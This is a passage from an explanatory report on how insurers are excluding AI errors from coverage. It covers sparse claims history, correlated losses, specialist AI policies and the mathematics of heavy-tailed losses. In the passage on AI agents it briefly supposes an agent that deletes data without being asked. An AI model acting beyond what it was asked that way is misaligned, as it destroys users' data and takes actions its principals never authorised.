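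A separate exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley affects professional work more broadly. It removes coverage for claims attributable to almost any use of AI from errors and omissions policies and from policies covering company directors. Insurance Journal reports that it also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to notice AI content from someone else. A law firm with such a policy could be uninsured for a false AI-generated citation supplied by an outside lawyer.

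Insurance coverage for AI agents is also uncertain. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for them. Some existing policies cover errors by a "user." If that term means only an employee or contractor, these policies may not cover an agent that deletes data without being asked.

### Few claims, and little history

Insurers are excluding AI errors from coverage before they have paid much for them. In December 2025, analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI saw no insurance claims from bad language-model outputs, according to *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions* (Musselwhite, 2025). With computer-related losses, they said, insurers had changed their policies only after paying claims. In October 2026, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh still described "very limited claim activity to date," according to *Broad AI Exclusions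 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance and opposes broad exclusions, but its account matches Evercore's.

Lawsuits have grown faster than insurance claims. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. The growth was from a low base, and most of the cases have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they are weak evidence of how often AI makes severe errors in professional work.

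Insurers struggle to set prices without a history of claims. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three. CSIS gives two versions of the three failed criteria. Both include the maximum possible loss and insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI, but the third is the frequency of losses in one version and their average size in the other.

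CSIS's examples of losses range from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, to $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. CSIS attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, but only some fit that description. Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who successfully used AI to defraud it. The $110 million in another example is the amount claimed from Google, not a sum it has paid. These amounts therefore can't be used to estimate how likely very large losses from AI errors are.

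Insurers also worry that many claims could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said the industry could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses." Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 full claims a year, totaling $10 million, but a single AI error that triggered a full claim on every policy would cost it $10 billion.

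| | Independent errors | One error shared by all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | $7 million to $13 million | Nothing |
| Worst plausible year | About $25 million | $10 billion |

The average cost is the same in both cases, so a premium based on it would also be the same. But with independent errors, $25 million would cover the claims in more than 99.99% of years. With a shared error, the insurer would need $10 billion to cover the claims in the one year in 1,000 when it occurs.

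Ordinary software has already caused a severe shared failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at about $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers, which suggests that even a highly visible failure of this kind may not put the responsible company out of business. Customers who have built a product into their systems cannot easily replace it.

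### Insurance made for AI

Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI errors. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a model fails to meet an agreed accuracy or error rate. According to CSIS, Armilla covers invented or inaccurate outputs with limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Testudo, which started selling insurance against AI lawsuits in January 2026, says its cover matches what the Verisk forms exclude, according to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*.

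In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, more than 90% said they needed insurance for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the available policies often have narrow conditions. One from AXA XL covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

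Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that helps insurers assess AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that specialist policies work best for frequent errors with limited costs. Kenneally classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that harmful outputs made up a small share of all the incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones. Standard cyber precautions, such as password checks and virus scanners, would not have helped in 329 of the incidents because they don't check whether an authorized decision is right. Dramatic incidents are more likely to be reported publicly, so these proportions may not hold for AI errors in general.

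### Do the exclusions show a heavy tail?

An insurer can cover losses with a heavy tail if it limits each payment. With a limit of *K*, the average payment for a loss *X* is

E[min(*X*, *K*)] = ∫₀ᴷ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*

Suppose the chance of a loss above *x* dollars is 1/(1 + *x*/10,000). This tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite, but if a policy caps each payment at $1 million, the average payment is 10,000 × ln(101), or about $46,000. Raising the cap to $25 million raises the average only to about $78,000. If insurers knew that AI errors followed this curve and occurred independently, they could set a premium for these errors and would not need to exclude them.

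Insurers don't know how losses from AI errors are distributed, or how often errors lead to claims. If an insurer has covered 1,000 firms for a year without a claim, the annual claim rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the rule of three at 95% confidence. If each claim could reach a limit of $1 million, the average annual cost per firm could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3,000. A cautious insurer could reasonably decline to offer cover at a price customers would accept, even if very large losses turned out to be rare.

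Insurers also exclude risks for reasons unrelated to how the losses are distributed. ISO introduced its generative AI exclusions alongside exclusions for assault and human trafficking, according to PropertyCasualty360's *General liability endorsements* (2025). An insurer may want to sell cover for a risk separately, or avoid arguments over whether an old policy covers a new technology.

The exclusions are therefore better evidence that insurers lack knowledge and worry about shared failures than that individual errors have a heavy tail. The small number of claims doesn't show that the tail is light either, because few AI systems worked without close supervision until recently, and clients may take years to discover a mistake and sue.

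Exclusions affect which firms survive, whatever the insurers' reasons for them. A firm without cover has to pay for a severe error from its own capital, so it is more likely to be ruined than an insured rival with the same AI. If insurers instead offered cover and charged less to firms that check their work and limit what agents can do, those firms would gain an advantage before any disaster occurred.

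Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of requiring better security. Insurers seldom had the means to check what their customers were doing. AI insurance sold in the same way could keep error-prone firms in business.
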